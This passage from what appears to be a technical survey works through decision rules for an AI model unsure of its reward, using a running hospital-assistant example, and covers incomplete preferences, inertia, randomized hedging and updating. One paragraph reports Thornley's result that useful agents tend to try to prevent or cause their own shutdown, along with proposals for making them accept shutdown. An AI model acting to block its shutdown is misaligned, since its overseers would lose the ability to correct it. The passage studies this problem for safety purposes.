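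Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as fundamental but consider Caution "quite extreme". Suppose a treatment is worth 1 point under 99 candidate rewards and −0.01 under the hundredth, while doing nothing is worth 0 under all of them. If every weighting is admissible, an agent that follows Caution rejects the treatment. An agent could instead pick a single weighting from the set and maximize expected value. Gilboa and colleagues point out that any completion of the ranking that satisfies both Consistency and the expected-utility axioms is equivalent to maximizing expected value under one such weighting. This agent always chooses an E-admissible policy, so in the hospital it would choose A or B, never C.

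Their theorem assumes that the agent can rank all sure outcomes, and that its preferences are incomplete only because it lacks probabilities. Someone who can't decide between a small rental car and a comfortable one may fit this description, if they are undecided because they don't know how much they will drive. A diner who can't choose between steak and lobster usually isn't missing any information. An assistant is like the driver if its designers had a definite goal. If they never settled how to trade comfort against recovery, it is more like the diner, and Dubra and colleagues' theorem describes it better.

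### Finding every policy that some reward makes optimal

With three policies, it is easy to see which ones are E-admissible. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, give a method for finding them in larger planning problems, where linear constraints define the set of feasible rewards. They call a policy "nondominated" if it is optimal under at least one feasible reward.

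Their method tests whether a policy is optimal. A policy is optimal under a reward if the agent can't gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. For a fixed policy, the condition that rules out a gain from each such deviation is a linear inequality in the reward. Together, these inequalities define the region of rewards under which the policy is optimal, and the regions for different policies together cover the feasible set. In the hospital example, the feasible rewards form a line from R2 to R1. B's region runs from a weight of 0 to 4/9, A's runs from 4/9 to 1, and C has no region.

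The algorithm explores these regions one at a time:

1. Pick any feasible reward and find its optimal policy.
2. Use the inequalities to work out that policy's region.
3. For each boundary, solve a linear program to find a reward just beyond it.
4. Find the optimal policy for that reward, and add it to the list if it is new.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each new policy until none remain.

An earlier algorithm by Regan and Boutilier searched for rewards under which a small change to a known policy would beat every policy on the list. Oh and Kim's method uses linear programs that don't grow with the list, as the earlier algorithm's did, so its running time is proportional to the number of policies it finds. It was orders of magnitude faster in their tests.

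The list can still be very long. In random problems with 16 situations, five actions and rewards that varied in two dimensions, about 30 policies on average were optimal for some reward. With 64 situations and four dimensions, the average was 10,697. In the worst case, every deterministic policy is on the list. The list helps in computing minimax regret, because the rival policy that causes the most regret is always on it. An approximate version of the algorithm, which follows random lines through the set of rewards, came within 1% of the smallest possible regret using only about 840 of the 10,697 policies. But an assistant that knows only which policies are permissible still needs another rule to choose one.

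### When people cannot compare two options

The people who teach an assistant may have incomplete preferences too. When developers collect comparisons for a reward model, they usually don't let people say they can't compare two answers. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this makes reasonable people look irrational.

In their model, a person cares about two things and has no fixed way to trade them off. When forced to choose, the person applies a weight that varies randomly around some intended value. Suppose a nurse intends to weight comfort and recovery equally, but the weight on comfort varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The nurse picks A over C whenever the weight is above 0.4, or about 84% of the time, and picks C otherwise. A robot that assumes a single utility function would treat the reversals as mistakes. If C were replaced by a treatment worth 5 under both rewards,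 the nurse would choose that treatment every time, because there is nothing to trade off.

The apparent mistakes matter because, in the off-switch game, a robot that is certain what a person wants never gains by deferring to that person if they sometimes choose wrongly. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that two options are incomparable, and having the robot learn several utility functions. If the person is rational, no alternative to deferring is then better on every function. They demonstrate the learning step on a simulated person with two hidden utility functions. From 100 choices among 60 options, their model recovered both functions, up to changes that would not affect the choices.

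This is a good argument for recording incomparability, though the guarantee is modest. Deferring may be unbeaten only because the robot can't rank it against acting, which leaves the robot undecided. Forcing a robot to choose also doesn't always make it ignore people. If it is uncertain about their goals, it may still defer to someone who makes mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the same three researchers expect robots to defer more often when they have several utility functions to learn, because several are harder to estimate than one.

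People would also press an "incomparable" button for two different reasons. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish people with competing objectives from people who can't tell two similar options apart. Developers could separate the two cases by improving one option slightly and asking again. The improvement should often settle a near-tie, but it wouldn't resolve a conflict between comfort and recovery.

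Incomplete preferences can also be used to make an agent accept being shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the button pressed. Useful agents tend to have such preferences. Thornley proposes giving the agent preferential gaps between courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times. As *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains, the agent then doesn't mind shifting probability from one shutdown time to another. Indifference wouldn't be enough, because a slightly better result on the task would make the agent prefer one time. Benavoli and colleagues instead suggest giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other goal.

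### Is the status quo a safe default?

Inertia appeals to designers because it stops an agent from making drastic changes based on a doubtful goal. The central problem in Bewley's published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is how to make the inertia assumption precise and defend it as rational. It can't be defended just by pointing out that people behave this way. In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) found that people stick with the status quo disproportionately often, both in experiments and in university staff's real choices of health and retirement plans, and they regard this as a bias.

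The status quo is also hard to identify, because under their definition it can mean either doing nothing or keeping to one's current or previous decision. If a patient is on a sedative drip, doing nothing means letting the patient wake up when the bag runs out, while keeping to the previous decision means replacing the bag. A designer who defines the status quo as the previous decision protects the assistant's earlier choices, including its mistakes. If the assistant began sedation because of a faulty record, it will continue after someone corrects the record unless another policy is better under every weighting.

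Doing nothing is not always safe either. Suppose leaving a patient untreated is worth −5 under both R1 and R2. A, B and C are all better under both rewards, so an inert assistant will treat the patient, and whichever policy it considers first may become the new status quo. But suppose patients who did well in the training cases also needed few interventions, and the designers add a third candidate reward that favours few interventions. No treatment can beat inaction under that candidate, so the assistant will leave the patient untreated, even though R1 and R2 both favour treatment.

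Adding a candidate can only shrink the set of allowed changes or leave it the same. Suppose a proposed change has a 90% chance of being an improvement under any given candidate, independently of the others. The chance that it improves on the status quo under every candidate is 35% with ten candidates and 0.5% with fifty. A designer who lists more candidates to be thorough may therefore end up with an agent that never changes anything.

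Restricting the weights can prevent a small loss under one reward from blocking a larger gain under the others. Suppose C is worth 4 under all three rewards, while a new treatment is worth 9 under R1 and R2 but only 3 under the quiet-ward reward R3. If all the weight can go on R3, the loss of 1 point there blocks the gain of 5. If R3's weight can't exceed 50%, the new treatment is ahead by at least 2 points under every weighting. It remains blocked only if the designers allow weights on R3 of 5/6 or more, so a rough judgement about the weights is enough here, and that is easier to defend than an exact cap.

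Gilboa and Wang (2017) describe a kind of inertia that is easier to overcome. Their decision-maker holds several theories, one of which is that the current choice is best, and keeps that choice as long as this theory explains past cases better than any rival. One well-supported rival is enough to prompt a change, even if other theories conflict with it. An assistant following this rule could respond to a long run of complaints from staff without first satisfying every candidate reward.

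Staying with the status quo can also prevent learning. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, warns that it can keep a society from discovering the merits of innovations, and studies ways of trying several treatments at once. If the assistant tried sedation on a few patients, the staff would see the policy in practice and their reactions could be informative, although the trial itself wouldn't directly show whether comfort was the goal.

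### Money pumps and missed gains

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that someone could exploit them. Let A+ be a slightly better form of sedation, worth 11 under R1 and 1 under R2. With every weighting admissible, C is unranked against both A+ and A. An assistant willing to follow either of two unranked policies could therefore swap A+ for C and later C for A, losing a point under both rewards even though each swap seemed acceptable. If someone charges for going back to A+, the cycle can repeat, which is why philosophers call it a *money pump*.

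Inertia blocks the pump at the first step, because C isn't better than A+ under every weighting. More generally, an inert assistant accepts only swaps that raise its expected value under every admissible weighting, so as long as the weight set stays the same, no series of swaps can lead it to something worse than what it started with.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defends agents that move more freely between unranked options. Such an agent can work out in advance which final results of the whole series are permissible. Keeping A+ and ending with C are both permissible, but ending with A is not, because A+ was available and is better under both rewards. An agent that can't foresee the offers could get similar protection by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up.

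This makes the agent's permissible choices depend on its history. An assistant that reached C by giving up A+ must refuse A, while one that started with C may accept it, although both now face the same two options with the same consequences. Some decision theorists think past options should be irrelevant to the current choice. A computer program can easily remember them, so the requirement is at least practical.

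Inertia needs no such memory, but it can miss gains. Suppose an inert assistant runs nine wards, all following C, scoring 36 points in total under each reward. If it considers one ward at a time, it refuses both sedation and exercise, because each is worse than C under one of the rewards. Sedating the patients on four wards and exercising those on the other five would score 40 points under both R1 and R2. The assistant would accept that plan if someone proposed it for all nine wards together.

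## Randomized policies as hedges

Splitting nine wards between sedation and exercise scored more than the moderate course under both rewards. An assistant with only one patient can't divide patients between treatments, but it can choose the treatment at random. Each treatment does well under the reward where the other fails, so following policy A with probability 4/9 and policy B otherwise again gives an expected value of 4.44 under both rewards. Any probability of A between 0.4 and 0.5 gives a higher expected value than C under both rewards.

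The minimax-regret mix, which chooses A with probability 5/9, doesn't protect the worst case in this way. It is worth only 3.56 under R2, which is less than C guarantees.

In Grand-Clément's example, the simplest case, one action is worth 1 and the other is worth nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Choosing by a fair coin guarantees an average of ½ per step, while either action alone guarantees nothing. Grand-Clément also mentions a drawback in health care, where it may be hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator makes part of the decision.

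### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used this kind of hedge in 1961 to criticize Ellsberg's choices. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, give a version with two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the second holds green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. People can bet on white, green or yellow, and many choose white because its 49% chance of winning is known.

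Raiffa's advice would be to toss a fair coin, then bet on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. If the second urn holds g green balls, the chance of winning is

½ · g/100 + ½ · (100 − g)/100 = ½,

whatever g is. The coin therefore gives a known 50% chance, which beats white. Someone who bets on white is like the assistant when it chooses C, because both accept a safe option although a mix of the risky ones is better in every state.

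### Does the coin or the reward come first?

Whether the coin removes the ambiguity depends on how the agent combines the two kinds of uncertainty. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, show this with tables in which the rows are the results of a coin toss and the columns are the colours in an urn. The same kind of table works for the hospital:

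| | R1 is true | R2 is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin selects A (probability 4/9) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin selects B (probability 5/9) | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Average over the coin | 4.44 | 4.44 | |

An agent that treats the true reward as fixed before the toss averages down each column and then takes the minimum, which gives 4.44. An agent that treats the toss as coming first takes the minimum along each row and then averages, which gives 0. If the weight on R1 can range only from 0.3 to 0.6, the first agent's score is still 4.44 and the second's rises to 3.11, so the second agent still prefers C. Monet and Vergopoulos consider both orders plausible and argue that many decision problems don't specify which is correct.

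Most of the rules in earlier sections use Anscombe and Aumann's setting, which assumes the first order because its lotteries come after the state. In *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, Eichberger and Kelsey (1996) prove that the order matters for people with *non-additive beliefs*, which represent ambiguity by letting the numbers attached to "black" and "not black" add up to less than 1. These people may strictly prefer to randomize in Anscombe and Aumann's setting. In a setting like Savage's, where the coin is part of the state of the world, they are indifferent to randomizing unless they prefer one randomizing device to another with the same probabilities. However, *Stochastically Independent Randomization and Uncertainty Aversion* shows that a common version of these preferences reduces to expected utility if the coin must be independent of everything else. The indifference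 may therefore reflect a limitation of that model more than a general fact about randomization.

Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. An agent whose plans agree with its later preferences is indifferent to a coin toss before the ambiguity resolves, but may strictly prefer some tosses afterwards. In the hospital example, an assistant that would value A at 0 after heads and B at 0 after tails has no reason to value the toss above 0. They argue that the dispute over Epstein's objections to the smooth model also depends on whether the randomization comes before or after the ambiguity resolves.

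Other models allow cases in between. *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2022) mentions one by Saito in which a parameter sets how valuable hedging is. Suppose the assistant's score gives weight δ to the first order and 1 − δ to the second. The mix is then worth 4.44δ, so the assistant prefers it to C only if δ is above 0.9.

In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ke and Zhang (2020) attribute partial hedging to when nature settles the unknown probabilities. Their agent believes that nature has already chosen a *scenario*, a set of possible probabilities, and will choose one member of it after the agent moves. The agent can hedge against the first choice but not the second. Suppose the weight on R1 ranges from 0.8 to 1 in one scenario and from 0 to 0.2 in the other. In the first scenario, A is worth at least 8 and B at least 0. In the second, A is worth at least 0 and B at least 6.4. The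 4/9 mix is therefore worth 3.56 in both, which is less than C.

This distinction is useful for learned rewards. If the designers had a definite goal in mind before the assistant tossed the coin, randomizing between treatments is a hedge. If they never decided how to trade comfort against recovery and will judge the treatment after seeing it, their verdict may depend on which one the coin selected. Randomizing then offers little protection, and it offers none against a critic who always finds a standard by which the selected treatment fails.

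### The complete class theorem

To an observer, an agent that can randomize also looks more like an ordinary expected-value maximizer. Wald's complete class theorem (1947) implies that if an agent can randomize freely, any policy that no alternative beats under every candidate reward maximizes expected value for some weights on the candidates. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) treats the case of finitely many distributions and decisions, which fits a short list of rewards and policies.

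The reason is geometric. Plot each policy by its values under R1 and R2. A is at (10, 0), B at (0, 8) and C at (4, 4), and randomizing makes every point in the triangle between them available. The worst-case optimum is (4.44, 4.44). Any point that is better under both rewards lies above and to the right of it, and none of those points is in the triangle. Because both regions are convex, a straight line through the optimum separates them:

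4/9 · V₁ + 5/9 · V₂ = 4.44.

The coefficients can't be negative, because the line would then cut through the region of better points. So they can serve as weights, with 4/9 on R1. They give the same least favourable average of R1 and R2 that the linear program produced. An agent that maximized expected reward under this average could also have chosen the mix.

*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that violate expected utility, but always chooses as if maximizing it, even when using the worst-case rule. Bade extends this to agents who receive information before they act, provided they carry out their plans. An observer can't tell such an agent's attitude to ambiguity from its choice. In the hospital example, the worst-case mix, the minimax-regret mix and the mixes that the smooth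 rule selects all lie on the line from A to B, so the same weight of 4/9 explains them all.

The worst-case rule still selects one mix from all the policies that tie at this weight. It also sets the weights, which don't behave like beliefs. Suppose a better sedative raises A's value under R1 from 10 to 20. The best mix now uses A with probability 2/7, and the weight on R1 under which that mix is optimal falls from 4/9 to 2/7. A better sedative is no evidence about what the designers wanted, so someone who thought there was a 44% chance that comfort was the goal would have no reason to change their mind. The weights depend on the available policies, so they can differ from one decision to the next unless the agent plans all its decisions together.

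### Sticking to the result

Suppose the assistant's weighted coin selects A. The toss revealed nothing about the goal, but A now has a worst case of 0, while C still guarantees 4. If the assistant applies the worst-case rule again, it abandons A for C. If a second toss is allowed, it is better than C, with a worst-case expected value of 4.44, but after that toss the assistant will prefer a third. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang describe a person who keeps tossing the coin for this reason and may end up betting on white after all.

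Bade proves that this conflict is general. If an ambiguity-averse agent always carries out its plans, and learning the result of an independent coin toss doesn't change its preferences about everything else, then it must satisfy the independence axiom, so it isn't strictly averse to ambiguity. A strictly averse agent must give up one of these two conditions. It can stick to A after the toss because A was part of a good plan, but then its preferences depend on a coin that has nothing to do with the patient. Or it can keep its preferences and not follow through on the plan.

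Bade's proposal, *dynamic semi-consistency*, lets the agent reconsider its plan after a coin toss but requires it to follow its plans when it receives real information. Because the agent foresees that it would abandon the coin's result, it randomizes only among policies that were already best on their own. In the hospital example, only policy C qualifies, so the assistant scores 0.44 points lower under both rewards than it would if it could commit.

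Software has an advantage over people here, because designers can make the toss before deployment and install only the selected policy. But many planning programs recalculate the best action at every step, and a program that does this with the worst-case rule would override the result of the toss. The hospital staff could also override it, because they have the same reason to switch to C if they share the designers' doubts and see the assistant sedating everyone.

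### One patient or many

Randomization is hardest to justify for a single irreversible treatment. The patient will receive either sedation or exercise, and if the coin selects the wrong one, the result is worth 0. The guarantee of 4.44 is an average over many tosses, and this coin will be tossed only once. An agent that cares about expected value under each reward can accept that, but one that wants this particular patient to be safe should choose C.

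With many patients, an agent can replace the coin with a schedule, such as sedating four wards out of nine and exercising the other five. This plan scores 40 points under each reward without averaging over coin tosses, and the order of the coin and the reward no longer matters. In Grand-Clément's example with a discount factor of 0.9, alternating between the two actions is worth 5.26 under one reward and 4.74 under the other, so it guarantees 4.74, close to the coin's 5.

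A schedule is also better than a separate toss for each ward. If nine wards each use sedation with probability 4/9, they beat C under both rewards only when exactly four of them use it, which happens 26% of the time. With 900 wards, the share using sedation is usually close to 4/9, and the tosses beat C under both rewards more than 99% of the time. A single toss shared by every copy of the assistant doesn't give this protection for any number of wards, because the copies either all follow A or all follow B.

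The schedule also solves the commitment problem, as long as the assistant counts what it has already achieved. After sedating four wards, it has 40 points under R1 and none under R2. Exercising the remaining five would bring the totals to 40 and 40, while using C on them would bring the totals to 60 and 20, so the assistant sticks to the plan. An assistant that considered only the remaining wards would start a new schedule, and one that considered them one at a time would choose C for each.

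All this assumes that points for different patients can be added together. If the goal was comfort, five wards got a worthless treatment to keep the total safe. Some people would find that harder to defend than giving everyone the moderate course.

### Do people hedge with coins?

Laboratory studies suggest that people seldom construct such hedges. Dominiak and Schnedler (2009), in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization*, asked people to value bets on a known urn, bets on an unknown urn, and a "chameleon ticket" that a coin toss turned into a bet on either yellow or white in the unknown urn. If a wish to hedge underlies ambiguity aversion, people who dislike the unknown urn should value the chameleon ticket more than a plain bet on that urn. They found no such relationship, and quite a few ambiguity-averse people valued the ticket less than the plain bet. Oechssler, Rau and Roomets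 (2019), in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom*, also found little hedging with a fair coin, although they made the opportunity fairly obvious.

One explanation is that people don't understand what the coin does. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang tested this with their 49% urn. Some groups could choose a bet that the experimenters would settle by tossing a coin after drawing the balls, so participants didn't have to commit to following the result themselves. Some also watched short videos. One video explained the bet by the colour of the ball, showing that the chance of winning is 50% either way. The other explained it by the result of the toss, showing that neither heads nor tails gives a known chance of winning. These are the two orders of reasoning in the hospital table.

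| Video shown | Chose the coin | Chose white |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 37% |
| By colour of ball | 67% | 29% |
| By result of toss | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 55% | 23% |

The groups had only about 50 people each, but the explanation clearly mattered. In other groups, where people had to imagine a coin and act on it themselves, 58% chose white after both videos, compared with 45% without any videos. People who understood the hedge seemed willing to use it when someone else would carry it out, but not when they had to rely on themselves. Even when the coin bet was available and both videos had explained it, 23% chose white, which no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows.

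*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) found signs that experiments can accidentally let people hedge. Many experiments ask people for several choices and pay for one at random, which can provide the same hedge as Raiffa's coin. The study offered €10 for guessing the colour of a chip from a bag with known contents, or €10.20 for a bag with unknown contents. When people made a single choice, 50% took the known bag. When they chose once for red and once for blue, and a die determined which choice counted, only 25% to 29% took the known bag both times. About half of the ambiguity-averse people therefore seem to have treated the two choices as one hedged bet.

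Rolling the die before drawing the chips rather than after made no significant difference. Oechssler and colleagues also found that the order seemed not to matter to people, although it is central to the theory. In a follow-up, Baillon and colleagues filled the unknown bag only after people had chosen, which should make a mental coin toss useless according to Saito and to Ke and Zhang. People chose much as before, so they had probably not been tossing mental coins.

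Some evidence suggests that people might not follow through. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) had people choose before and after receiving a signal about an Ellsberg urn. Ambiguity-averse people were more likely to ignore branches that could no longer occur than to stick to their original plans. Someone who reasons that way after a coin toss picks A would consider A alone, see its worst case of 0, and go back to C.

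## Why plans reverse after an update, and how consistency can be restored

An assistant that overrides the result of its own coin toss has learned nothing about its goal from the toss, but it can abandon a good plan in the same way when it does learn something.

Suppose the designers built a third of their hospital assistants to serve comfort (R1) and the rest to serve either recovery (R2) or a quiet ward (R3), in unknown proportion. An assistant that doesn't know its purpose gives R1 a weight of 1/3 and allows R2 any weight from 0 to 2/3. Tomorrow the staff will say whether the assistant's goal is a quiet ward. If it is, the assistant will run a quiet routine worth 1 point. If it isn't, the assistant must choose between mild sedation, worth 1 point under R1 only, and exercise, worth 1 point under R2 only.

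| Plan | R1 | R2 | R3 | Lowest expected value today | After the staff rule out R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f: sedation unless quiet was the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| g: exercise unless quiet was the goal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

Today plan g guarantees 2/3, because the weights on R2 and R3 always add up to 2/3. Plan f guarantees only 1/3, because R3 might have no weight. Then the staff say that quiet wasn't the goal, which rules out R3. *Full Bayesian updating* applies Bayes' rule separately to every weighting in the set. A weighting that gave R2 a weight of w now gives R1 a weight of (1/3)/(1/3 + w), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. Sedation still guarantees 1/3, but exercise now guarantees 0, so the assistant drops the exercise it had planned.

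*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows how such a reversal can leave someone worse off in every state. Suppose the assistant can either commit to f today or give up 0.1 points to keep the choice open. It keeps the choice open, because g still guarantees 0.57 after the deduction. Tomorrow it switches to sedation and ends up with 0.1 points less than f would have earned, whichever reward is true.

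The reversal also occurs with a narrower range of weights. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version in which the weight on R2 lies between 1/4 and 5/12. Plan g leads by 0.67 to 0.58 before the update, but sedation leads by 0.44 to 0.43 after it.

### Reversals without any news about the goal

An agent can also reverse its plan if it ignores the reward it has already earned. Suppose the assistant has earned 4 points under R1 and none under R2, every weighting of R1 and R2 is admissible, and one decision remains. Option L is worth 0 under R1 and 3 under R2, and option M is worth 1 under both.

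| Option | Future reward | Worst case | Total reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0, 3 | 0 | 4, 3 | 3 |
| M | 1, 1 | 1 | 5, 1 | 1 |

An assistant that compares total rewards, including past ones, chooses L, while one that compares only future rewards chooses M. An agent that maximizes expected value never has this problem, because past rewards add the same amount to both options under any single weighting of the candidate reward functions. Under the worst-case rule, past rewards cancel only if they are equal under every candidate.

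The assistant can stay consistent either by computing its whole policy at the start and following it, or by keeping a running total of points for each candidate reward function and adding it in whenever it replans. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the assistant must give that total more weight relative to future points as time passes, because a point earned at the start counts as much as 2.9 points earned ten days later.

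Running totals don't help when chance decides which situation the agent faces. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a patient is equally likely to arrive at either of two wards, and the reward depends on an unknown number t between 0 and 1. On the north ward, treatment earns 1 − t and waiting earns −1. On the south ward, treatment earns 2t − 1 and waiting earns 0.

Before the patient arrives, the best plan is to treat on the north ward and toss a fair coin on the south ward. Its expected value is

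½ · (1 − t) + ½ · ½ · (2t − 1) = ¼,

whatever t is. Treatment on the south ward does well exactly when treatment on the north ward does badly, so some of it works as a hedge. But once the patient has arrived on the south ward, treatment could lose a whole point, and an assistant that replans there waits for certain. If it always replans on arrival, its guarantee beforehand falls from ¼ to 0. The patient's arrival revealed nothing about t.

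### When ruling out a candidate does no harm

The reversal between f and g depended on partial information about the weights, specifically that R1 had a weight of exactly 1/3. Without that information, every weighting is admissible, and the assistant compares each plan's lowest value across the candidates. That minimum is 0 for both plans before and after the staff's answer, so there is no reversal.

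In general, ruling out R3 cannot reverse a strict preference between two plans that have the same value under R3. Suppose plans f and g both have value c under R3, and their lowest values under the other candidates are m_f and m_g. Before R3 is ruled out, f scores the smaller of m_f and c, and g scores the smaller of m_g and c. If g scores strictly higher, f's score must be below c, so it equals m_f, and m_g is greater than m_f. After R3 is ruled out, the scores are m_f and m_g, so g still scores higher.

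Ties are the exception. If c is 0 and no value is negative, both plans score 0 before the update, and f may turn out better after it. Switching to f then doesn't lower the original guarantee. Designers can prevent even this switch by breaking ties in favour of the plan that does best on each branch.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize every complete ranking that dislikes ambiguity and produces Ellsberg's choices. Their criticism doesn't apply to the plain minimum, because it ranks all four of Ellsberg's bets equally. So an agent that uses the minimum over a list of candidate reward functions, with no information about their weights, can safely cross candidates off.

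It can't safely use evidence that merely makes a candidate less likely, however. Return to policies A (10 under R1, 0 under R2), B (0 and 8) and C (4 and 4). Suppose a nurse who names the true goal 90% of the time is about to speak. Following the nurse's answer, with A for "comfort" and B for "recovery", is worth 9 under R1 and 7.2 under R2, far more than C. The nurse then says "comfort". Bayes' rule turns a weight of w on R1 into

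0.9w / (0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)),

which still ranges from 0 to 1 as w does. The assistant ignores the nurse and chooses C.

Asking more nurses wouldn't help. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that an agent that starts with no prior information learns nothing from full Bayesian updating (also called the generalized Bayes rule), however strong the data. Restricting the weights slightly solves this. If they run from 0.01 to 0.99, two independent "comfort" answers raise the lowest weight on R1 to 0.45, and the assistant chooses A.

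### Why no general rule can avoid the conflict

*Dynamic consistency* requires an agent that receives new information to still prefer the plan it made for that case. *Consequentialism* requires the agent to ignore past events and branches that can no longer occur.

To see why consequentialism and dynamic consistency conflict, suppose the quiet routine is worth 0 points instead of 1. Plan f then guarantees 1/3 and plan g guarantees 0, so the assistant plans to sedate, whereas it planned to exercise when the routine was worth 1. Once the staff rule out R3, the assistant faces the same choice in both cases. Consequentialism therefore requires the same treatment in both, but dynamic consistency requires the assistant to follow its original plans, which differ. The four plans are Ellsberg's four bets, with R1, R2 and R3 replacing red, black and yellow.

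Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad* that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together are equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle combined with his rule for updating. Since Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle, anyone who makes them must give up some dynamic consistency or some consequentialism. Siniscalchi regards this as a trade-off, while Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard it as a reason to reconsider the Ellsberg choices.

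Their main argument against giving up consequentialism concerns sunk costs. An urn holds 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow ones in unknown proportion. Someone can pay $3 for a prize of $10 if the ball is yellow. They then learn whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, they bet on black or red for $10. For a person who takes the worst case and values money at face value, the best plans are:

| Initial decision | Later bet | Lowest expected payoff |
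|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | Black | $3.33 |
| Pay $3 | Red | $3.67 |

So this person pays the fee and plans to bet on red. If the fee were above $3.33, they would keep their money and plan to bet on black. Suppose they stick to their plan and learn that the ball isn't yellow. They then bet on red if they paid and on black if they didn't, even though the fee can't be recovered and the two bets are the same either way. Their choice therefore depends on a sunk cost, which economics students learn to ignore.

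The bet changes because the fee bought a prize on yellow, which made red the better hedge. The $3 itself has no effect, because it lowers every payoff equally and so leaves the maxmin ranking of bets unchanged. The objection is therefore about remembering a prize that can no longer be won. It doesn't apply to running totals, because the 4 points that the assistant earned under R1 are still part of how well things went if comfort was the goal.

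### Full Bayesian, maximum-likelihood and partial updating

Full Bayesian updating also ignores how much probability each weighting assigned to the news. In 1993 Gilboa and Schmeidler studied the opposite extreme, *maximum-likelihood updating*, which keeps only the weightings that assigned the news the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those.

*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) proposes a compromise between full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating. In its example, Kate is saving for retirement and consults three experts, who give economic growth probabilities of 7/12, 1/6 and 1/12. She then learns that the economy isn't growing. Under full Bayesian updating, she trusts all three as much as before, including the one who thought growth more likely than not. Under maximum-likelihood updating, she trusts only the third, although the second had given this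 outcome a probability of 5/6. *Partial Bayesian updating* sets a threshold between 0 and 1, and keeps a forecast if the probability it gave the news is at least that fraction of the highest probability any forecast gave it. A threshold of 0 gives full Bayesian updating, and a threshold of 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating.

The choice of rule matters a great deal for an assistant that listens to nurses. Suppose the assistant starts by treating every weighting as admissible, and then two nurses, who are each right 90% of the time, disagree.

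| Rule | After "comfort" | After "comfort", then "recovery" | After "recovery", then "comfort" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | 0 to 1, chooses C | 0 to 1, chooses C | 0 to 1, chooses C |
| Partial, threshold 0.5 | 0.88 to 1, chooses A | 0.44 to 1, chooses A | 0 to 0.56, chooses C |
| Maximum likelihood | 1, chooses A | 1, chooses A | 0, chooses B |

The ranges are the weights on R1. Maximum likelihood makes the assistant certain after one fallible answer, and no later answer can change that. Partial updating is less extreme, but the order of the answers still affects the treatment. Kovach proves that full Bayesian updating is the only rule in this family that never depends on the order. A designer therefore has to choose between an agent that may learn too slowly and one that gives too much influence to whoever answers first.

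None of these rules removes the original conflict. Maximum likelihood keeps only the weighting with 2/3 on R2, so exercise scores 2/3 and sedation 1/3. This preserves the plan to exercise when the quiet routine is worth 1 point. But the scores are the same when the routine is worth nothing, and in that case the assistant had planned to sedate. In this example, maximum likelihood is equivalent to assuming that the lost branch was always worth 1 point. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating each reverse at least one of the two plans.

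Some reversals may not come from disliking ambiguity. In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, Suleymanov (2025) describes a person indifferent between betting on red and on blue from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. On hearing that the ball isn't green, this person may infer that the urn probably holds more blue balls than green, and now prefer to bet on blue. Suleymanov notes that Bleichrodt and colleagues found that about one in five ambiguity-neutral people violated dynamic consistency.

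If one plan beats another under every admissible weighting and the two are equal under R3, full Bayesian updating preserves that ranking under every updated weighting, because Bayes' rule only rescales the difference between them. Kovach cites a proof by Ghirardato and co-authors that this property characterizes full Bayesian updating. An agent that leaves its status quo only for a unanimous improvement can therefore update this way without regretting the improvements it planned. Plan g was never a unanimous improvement over f, since f is better whenever R2 has a weight below 1/3.

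### Rectangular weight sets

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed keeping both principles by restricting the weight set. Any two admissible weightings, P and Q, can be combined by using P for the probability of each possible piece of news and Q for the weights on the candidates once the news has arrived. The set is *rectangular* for that news if every such combination is also admissible. The agent can then work out the worst case one stage at a time, as with uncertain transitions.

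The assistant's set fails this test. Let P put probability 1/3 on R1 and 2/3 on R3, and let Q put 1/3 on R1 and 2/3 on R2. Under P, the news that quiet wasn't the goal has probability 1/3. Under Q, R1 has probability 1/3 after that news. Multiplying the two gives R1 a probability of 1/9, but according to the designers' records it should be 1/3.

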